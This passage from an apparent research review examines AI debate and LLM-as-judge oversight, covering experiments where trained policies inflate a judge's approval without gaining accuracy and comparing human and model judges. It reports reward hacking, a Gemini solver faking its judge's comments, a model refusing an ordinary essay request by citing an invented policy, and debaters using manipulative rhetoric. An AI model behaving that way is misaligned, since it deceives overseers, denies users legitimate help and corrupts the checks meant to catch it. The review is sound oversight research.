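They also ran the debates with another copy of Qwen as the judge. This judge classified solutions almost perfectly at the start, and the baseline, debate and RLVR gave similar results. As in Elasky and colleagues' tests, most of debate's advantage disappeared when the judge was as capable as the debaters. Even this judge gradually began to reject more correct solutions, so its high initial accuracy delayed the critic from exploiting it but did not prevent it.

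### Approval can rise without accuracy

Without a critic, a judge can become almost useless even as training raises its approval rate. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-4B answer grade-school math problems and judge its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Training then favored answers the judge had accepted over those it had rejected. Zhou restricted the model's reasoning when it answered, which kept its accuracy at about 20% and left many wrong answers that could win the judge's approval. After two rounds of training, the judge approved 94% of answers, up from 72%, but still only 20% were correct.

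The size of this gap depends on how often the model is wrong:

approval rate − accuracy = (1 − accuracy) × share of wrong answers accepted − accuracy × share of right answers rejected

The gap between a judge's rating of a model and the model's actual accuracy cannot exceed 1 − accuracy. A judge can overrate a model that is right 20% of the time by up to 80 points, but can overrate one that is right 90% of the time by at most 10. When Zhou allowed the model to reason in full, its accuracy rose to 76–88%, and the gap was only about 9 to 13 points. A trial on easy problems would therefore make a judge look safer than it would be on hard ones.

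Before training, the judge accepted 65% of wrong answers and 96% of right ones, a Youden's J of 0.31, which is weak but looks usable as a reward. After training, J fell to 0.06. When Zhou rewarded correct answers directly, accuracy rose by about 3 points and the judge's approval wasn't inflated, so the inflation came from using the judge's approval as the reward.

Judges that were not used in the training were fooled too. Qwen3-14B accepted 57% of the model's wrong answers before training and 77% afterwards. Even a panel of three judges from different model families accepted 55%, though all three had to approve. So a judge's accuracy before training is a poor guide, even if a developer plans to check the results later with a stronger judge.

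Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma 3 12B as both model and judge. In three of five runs, the judge's approval rose without a gain in accuracy. All five runs began with the same model and judge, so the judge's starting accuracy could not have predicted which runs would fail.

When the judge had to write down its own answer first, it accepted about 1% of wrong answers, compared with 72% when Zhou only told it to recompute the answer. But this judge could solve 93% of the problems when allowed to reason, so it was much stronger than the restricted model it was judging. On programming problems, writing its own solution first made the smallest judge overrate the answers even more, because its solutions were mostly wrong. The method is therefore of little use for the weakest judges, which need the most help.

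### Similar agreement, different training

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* compares judges that reason before scoring with judges that don't. The judges scored responses to ordinary user requests, which have no answer key, so the researchers treated the scores of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as correct. They tuned smaller Qwen3 judges on those scores, measured how well each judge agreed with the larger model (100 would be perfect agreement), and then trained other models on the judges' scores.

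| Judge | Agreement before training | Result according to gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning, with scoring guidelines | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, learned to reason from gpt-oss-120b's examples | 85.9 | High scores |
| 4B, learned to reason without those examples | 85.1 | Reward hacking |

Only one of the four judges led to high scores. It ranked third on agreement, less than a point above a judge that failed. Larger judges without reasoning delayed the hacking, but none prevented it.

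The high scores also came from a kind of hacking. One model trained with the successful 4B judge learned to refuse requests. When a user asked for a short essay about self-improvement, it cited an invented policy against writing essays and added a note praising its own refusal. gpt-oss-120b rated such responses highly, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to guard against them. On a separate benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, the judge chose the model's creative writing over Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time.

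Scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then much faster, so a short trial could have missed the strategy. When a judge is scored against a stronger model, high agreement before training and favorable ratings from the stronger model afterwards are not enough, so a person also has to read the outputs.

Less accurate judgments can be more useful for training. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared true-or-false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10 on medical and scientific questions. With gpt-oss-20b as judge, ratings were less accurate in all four settings but led to better models in seven of eight comparisons. Ratings produced fewer ties, and the training algorithm learns only from differences in score between answers to the same question. Many of the improvements were small compared with the variation between runs.

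### Does the gap or the judge matter more?

Kenton and colleagues consider judge hacking worst when the judge is weaker than the policy. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tested whether the gap between judge and policy or the judge's own ability matters more. Wang trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on grade-school mathematics, using 12 combinations of policy and judge. The judge was at least as large as the policy in 11 of them.

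Wang measured the share of a judge's resistance to wrong answers that training removed. For example, a judge that accepts 20% of wrong answers at the start and 60% later has lost half of its resistance, because the share it rejects has fallen from 80% to 40%. Wang measured starting ability by AUC, the chance that the judge scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. Judges with a higher AUC tended to lose less resistance (a rank correlation of −0.69). The correlation between lost resistance and the gap in ability was weaker (−0.30) and could easily be chance.

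In one comparison that Wang planned in advance, the smaller policy trained with a 3B judge and the larger policy with a 7B judge. The 3B judge lost half of its resistance about 3.5 times sooner than the 7B judge, even though it had the bigger advantage over its policy. If the size of that advantage determined how quickly resistance fell, the 3B judge's resistance should have lasted at least as long.

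With only 12 combinations, Wang couldn't statistically separate the effects of the gap and the judge's ability. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it could solve the problems about as well as the policy could, so the experiment hardly tests the situation that concerns Kenton and colleagues. The experiment is still some of the better evidence that a judge's ability before training predicts something about what happens later.

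However, the prediction is rough. The smaller policy trained with three judges from different families, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters and an AUC between 0.83 and 0.89. The Qwen judge lost 37% of its resistance, the Llama judge 67% and the OLMo judge 85%.

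## Can weak language models stand in for human judges?

Three judges of similar ability from different model families held up very differently in training, so a model may also be a poor guide to how a person would judge. The 2018 debate proposal had a human judge, and a later talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, still describes "human-moderated AI-AI debate" as its main agenda. But most recent experiments use model judges, largely for practical reasons.

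One reason to use language models as judges is that human verdicts are expensive and slow. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) paid people $4.50 for a session of about 15 minutes that produced one verdict. A training run with 1,000 steps and 100 debates per step would need 100,000 verdicts. At the same rate, these would cost $450,000 and take about 25,000 hours of judging, and training would pause at each step until people had judged the batch.

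Models are also easier to test repeatedly. People remember questions they have already judged, so experimenters usually need new people for each protocol, and the groups may differ from the start. A model can judge the same question under every protocol with no memory of its earlier verdicts. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports 507 usable judgments from about 690 recruited people, and more than 75,000 judgments from models.

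A weak model can stand in for human judges if the protocols that help it also help people, and by similar amounts, even if it is right less often than they are. The hidden-story experiments of Khan and colleagues support the first condition better than the second. Debate raised accuracy by 28 points for both people and models, but consultancy raised it by 18 points for people and only 6 for models. An experimenter with only model judges would have picked the right protocol but overestimated its lead over consultancy, at 22 points instead of the 10 measured with people.

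Training adds another assumption, which is that debaters rewarded by a model judge would learn the same tricks as debaters rewarded by people.

### The first studies with human judges

In 2022, Parrish and colleagues tested short debates on hard QuALITY questions, with human judges who didn't have full access to the story. Neither one nor two turns of debate made the judges more accurate. Michael and colleagues had more success in 2023, when judges were ten percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy.

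Longer exchanges may explain the difference, but the two sets of experiments differed in other ways too. Michael and colleagues' debaters were also people, who knew more than the judges but were not otherwise more capable. Their results are good evidence that people can learn from a debate between well-informed opponents, but weaker evidence about debaters who can also out-argue the judges.

### Recording what people believed beforehand

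The study with 507 human judgments used Claude Opus 4.5 as both consultant and debater. Each participant first chose between two general statements, for example that people have developed supersonic aircraft or that they have not. They then chose between two more specific statements on the same topic and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In this example, one statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the other was that it supported exploratory research and later concluded that such flights weren't viable.

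Participants then read a three-round debate about the specific statements, or questioned a consultant for three rounds, and answered again. Each person saw only one debate or consultancy. The researchers aimed for an even split between people with true and false general beliefs, and randomly removed some responses where the split was too uneven.

Among the 92 people in the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028, corrected for multiple tests). Among the 80 in the consultancy condition, it barely changed, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. The table compares these human judges with Claude Sonnet 4, the only model that judged both protocols. The counts are calculated from the reported percentages.

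| Judge and protocol | Accuracy before and after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3%, 57.6% | 19 of 54 | 4 of 38 |
| People, consultancy | 51.3%, 48.8% | 16 of 39 | 18 of 41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3%, 78.9% | 5 of 28 | 17 of 162 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, consultancy | 84.4%, 76.6% | 7 of 30 | 22 of 162 |

The final accuracy after debate was 57.6%, with a standard error of about 5 points, so it is not clearly better than guessing. It is also only 9 points above the final accuracy after consultancy, and that difference has a standard error of nearly 8 points. The changed answers are more convincing evidence that debate helped. After a debate, 35% of the people who had been wrong switched to the right answer, while only 11% of those who had been right switched away from it. After consultancy, both groups switched at about the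 same rate, as they would if people simply tended to believe the consultant.

Two other groups of participants also read a debate and answered again before discussing it with others. Their accuracy rose by 11 and 4 points. Across all three groups (324 people), accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. Debate therefore probably helped people in this experiment, but by about 10 points instead of 16.

Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same general topic. They got 58.4% right, almost the same as people who answered the debated question. This might mean that they had revised their wider beliefs, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

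Debate helped mostly by correcting people who started with a false general belief. Their accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, so they were still wrong more often than right, while the accuracy of people who started with a true belief rose from 62% to 70%.

### When the judge already knows the answer

By contrast, the five larger model judges were already right on 85% to 93% of the questions before any debate, probably because the facts were in their training data. Debate therefore had much more room to lower their accuracy than to raise it.

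Much of the contrast between people, who improved with debate, and Claude Sonnet 4, which got worse, could come from their different starting accuracies. Claude Sonnet 4 abandoned right answers at the same rate as people, about 10.5%. It corrected wrong answers less often, at 18% compared with 35%, but the 18% is based on only 28 cases. A judge who started at Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy of 85.3% and switched at exactly the human rates would still have fallen to about 81.5%. At those rates, debate raises the accuracy of any judge who starts below about 77% and lowers the accuracy of any judge who starts above it.

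Real switching rates would not stay fixed. A judge who knows the subject should be harder to talk out of a right answer, and GPT-5.2 did improve from about the same starting accuracy. But the calculation shows why a change in accuracy is a poor way to compare judges whose starting accuracies differ widely.

To make the models' starting points more like people's, the researchers also told each model to answer from the perspective of someone with a particular general belief. The belief was true in half the cases and false in the other half.

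| Judge | Own beliefs, before and after debate | Assigned beliefs, before and after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9%, 90.4% | 51.5%, 52.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9%, 96.0% | 52.5%, 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8%, 91.3% | 50.3%, 60.1% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4%, 84.8% | 53.8%, 60.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3%, 78.9% | 52.3%, 50.8% |

Only the gains for GPT-5.2 with its own beliefs and for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o with assigned beliefs are statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro's gain of about 10 points is close to the combined gain for people. The paper's title is too sweeping, because some models did correct their judgments when they had more to correct.

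An assigned belief is a doubtful substitute for a real one, though. The researchers told the model to stay true to its assigned perspective but also to change its mind if the debate gave it strong reasons, and they acknowledge that these instructions may conflict. With an assigned false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13% to 8% accuracy after a debate, whereas people with false beliefs became much more accurate. Perhaps the model used the debate as more material for playing its part.

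Debate lowered the accuracy of all three small open models when they judged with their own beliefs, and Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The wide gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and a 4-billion-parameter model can't fully explain this, because the researchers presume that the gap is widest for people, and people improved. Most adults can easily follow the debates, which were at most 600 words long, but a very small model may have been unable to weigh two sides of an argument at all. If so, its failure is poor evidence about how people would do.

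The questions are another weakness. The researchers wrote the statements from reliable sources, but no experts checked them. One supposedly true statement is that 3D printing has enabled the fabrication of human organs, which a well-informed judge might reasonably dispute.

### Confidence and groups

People and models also differed in how their confidence changed. People's average confidence rose from 57 to 73 after consultancy, even though they were no more accurate, and from 58 to 68 after debate. Claude Sonnet 4 became slightly less confident after both. A developer who tested consultancy only on this model would not have seen that consultancy made people overconfident.

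Judges' confidence still helped predict their accuracy after a debate. In a larger pool of human judgments, 61% were right overall, compared with 74% of those made with a confidence of at least 75. A developer could use only the confident verdicts as reward, but a threshold of 85 would discard almost three quarters of all verdicts. Training might also teach debaters to make judges confident whether or not the judges are right.

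The researchers also combined the verdicts of people who had read the same debate, grouping them in threes after the fact. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident people raised accuracy after the debate to 65.3%. Discussion did not improve people's accuracy beyond what the debate had achieved.

Majority voting raised accuracy from 50.5% to 53.8% in groups of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, and groups of seven did not do significantly better. This was a harsh test because the researchers assigned the same belief to most of the copies in each group, which largely settled the vote in advance. When the copies discussed their answers, those in the minority changed them about three times as often as those in the majority, and copies that had been right gave in more often than copies that had been wrong. With seven judges drawn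 from different models and given different personas, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Experimenters who want to imitate a human jury should therefore avoid using only copies of one model.

### Rhetoric that works on people

People have weaknesses of their own that a trained debater might find. Liu and colleagues tested four of these weaknesses in October 2026, using debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. One model argued that the real culprit was guilty, and another accused an innocent suspect. Each side described the scene, made its case, then replied to the other. The judges had not read the story, and the debaters were not allowed to invent evidence.

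The researchers made one ordinary debate for each of four stories, then 64 altered versions in which one side used a manipulative style. The styles were:

- anchoring, which exploits people's tendency to hold on to the first information they receive
- fallacies, such as false dilemmas and straw man arguments
- jargon, meaning technical or legal language that adds nothing to the argument
- verbosity, or making the case longer

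The side accusing the culprit used the style in half of the altered debates, and the side accusing the innocent suspect used it in the other half. The opposing side's speeches stayed the same.

The analysis covered 369 people, each of whom judged one debate and earned a bonus of 50 cents for naming the real culprit. Liu and colleagues measured how much the style moved verdicts with a logistic model:

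log-odds of choosing side A = α + βX

X is 1 if side A uses the style, −1 if side B does and 0 if neither does. A positive β means the style attracts votes, and α measures any advantage side A has without it. Taken together, the four styles moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = 0.002). In an otherwise even debate, the manipulative side would win about 59% of the time. The estimates for the separate styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was significant, because relatively few people judged each one.

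Overall judge accuracy might not reveal this weakness at all. If the honest and dishonest sides use the style equally often, the resulting gains and losses in accuracy roughly cancel. Training would still reward debaters for using it. The advantage might disappear once both sides had learned the style, but the experiment never tested a debate in which both sides used it.

Part of the effect may also be reasonable. The verbose side got an extra supporting reason as well as more words, so some judges may have responded to a stronger case.

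The experiment also used six models to filter the altered debates. Liu and colleagues kept a debate only if the style swayed at least one model in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction, and otherwise generated a new version. The 8.6 points therefore apply to manipulations chosen because they worked on a model, and a random attempt might have a smaller effect. This selection is fairly realistic for a test of debate as a training method, since training also favors tactics that work. The result suggests that some rhetoric that fools models also fools people. To find out how well models predict what will fool people, the researchers would also have had to show participants the versions that failed on every model.

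### Shared errors and family preference

A model judge has usually been trained on much of the same text as the debaters, and may have learned the same mistakes. Suppose the debaters are wrong on 10% of questions and the judge, alone, on 20%. If their errors are independent, they are all wrong on only 2% of questions, so good debaters could correct up to 18 of the judge's 20 percentage points of error. If the judge makes every mistake that the debaters make, the debaters can correct at most 10 points. The experiments on medical images and on checking within model families suggest that real models fall between these extremes.

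People probably share fewer errors with a model than another model does. Debate can therefore correct more of their errors, which may be one reason why people gained more from it than most of the model judges did. An experiment with a model judge could thus underestimate how useful debate would be to a person. But people and models still share some mistakes, because models learn popular misconceptions from text that people wrote.

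A judge might also favor its own model family because the arguments sound like its own, as the GPT-3.5 and Llama judges seemed to in the replication on grade-school mathematics. This preference can't give either side an advantage in a debate between two copies of the same model, because both write in the same style, so it doesn't explain Claude Sonnet 4's poor results with Claude Opus 4.5 as debater. It could do more harm in consultancy, or when a judge reads a solution without a critic, because nothing offsets it there. Experimenters can easily check for it by repeating a test with a judge from another family.

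### From weak models to people supervising superhuman systems

Applying these results to superhuman AI requires extrapolating from model judges to people, and from a moderate gap in ability to an enormous one. A developer who plans to use the previous generation of models as judges can avoid the first extrapolation, because the experiment then uses the same kind of judge as training will. But someone still has to decide whether to trust that model.

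The main argument for extending the results from model judges to humans is that the judge in a debate should only have to check the last disputed point. If so, debate should work for any judge, human or model, that can check that point, however much more the debaters know. Experiments with model judges can test this across a wide range of judge abilities, which would be hard to do with people.

The argument depends on hard questions breaking down into points that a person can check. A choice between two short statements about supersonic flight may be a poor test of whether they do. *Empirical Progress on Debate* gives the example of a big report on public policy or scientific experimentation, where the supervisor doesn't understand the science. The flaw in such a report might be spread over many steps, each of which looks fine. Irving writes in an online comment that later oversight experiments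 have been too "underpowered" to detect the problem of obfuscated arguments. He hopes for more debate experiments with human participants and for datasets designed to bring the problem out. If he is right, the lack of obfuscated arguments in existing experiments is weak evidence that debate avoids the problem, whether the judges were people or language models.

How much weight to give the second step also depends on how hard alignment is in general. Irving and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, debated this at a conference in August 2026 (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*). Yudkowsky said he expected "superalignment", the alignment of AI far more capable than people, to be beyond current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving signaled strong disagreement. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky has little reason to be reassured by good results at small gaps, because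 the method could still fail at larger ones. For someone closer to Irving's view, experiments with progressively wider gaps and harder questions could gradually build a case for the method.

The first step is easier to test. Experimenters could give the same debates to people and to models that start with similar accuracy, without assigning beliefs to either. The debates could be about events that took place after the judge model's training data ends but before the debater's does.

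Researchers could also train debaters against a weak model and then show the results to people. Some tricks that fool the model would probably fail on people. The Gemini solver, for example, learned to fake comments from its judge, and a human judge would presumably notice comments they hadn't written. Other tricks might fool people too. Wen and colleagues' question-answering model learned from a reward model's scores and still became better at misleading people, though it trained without a critic.
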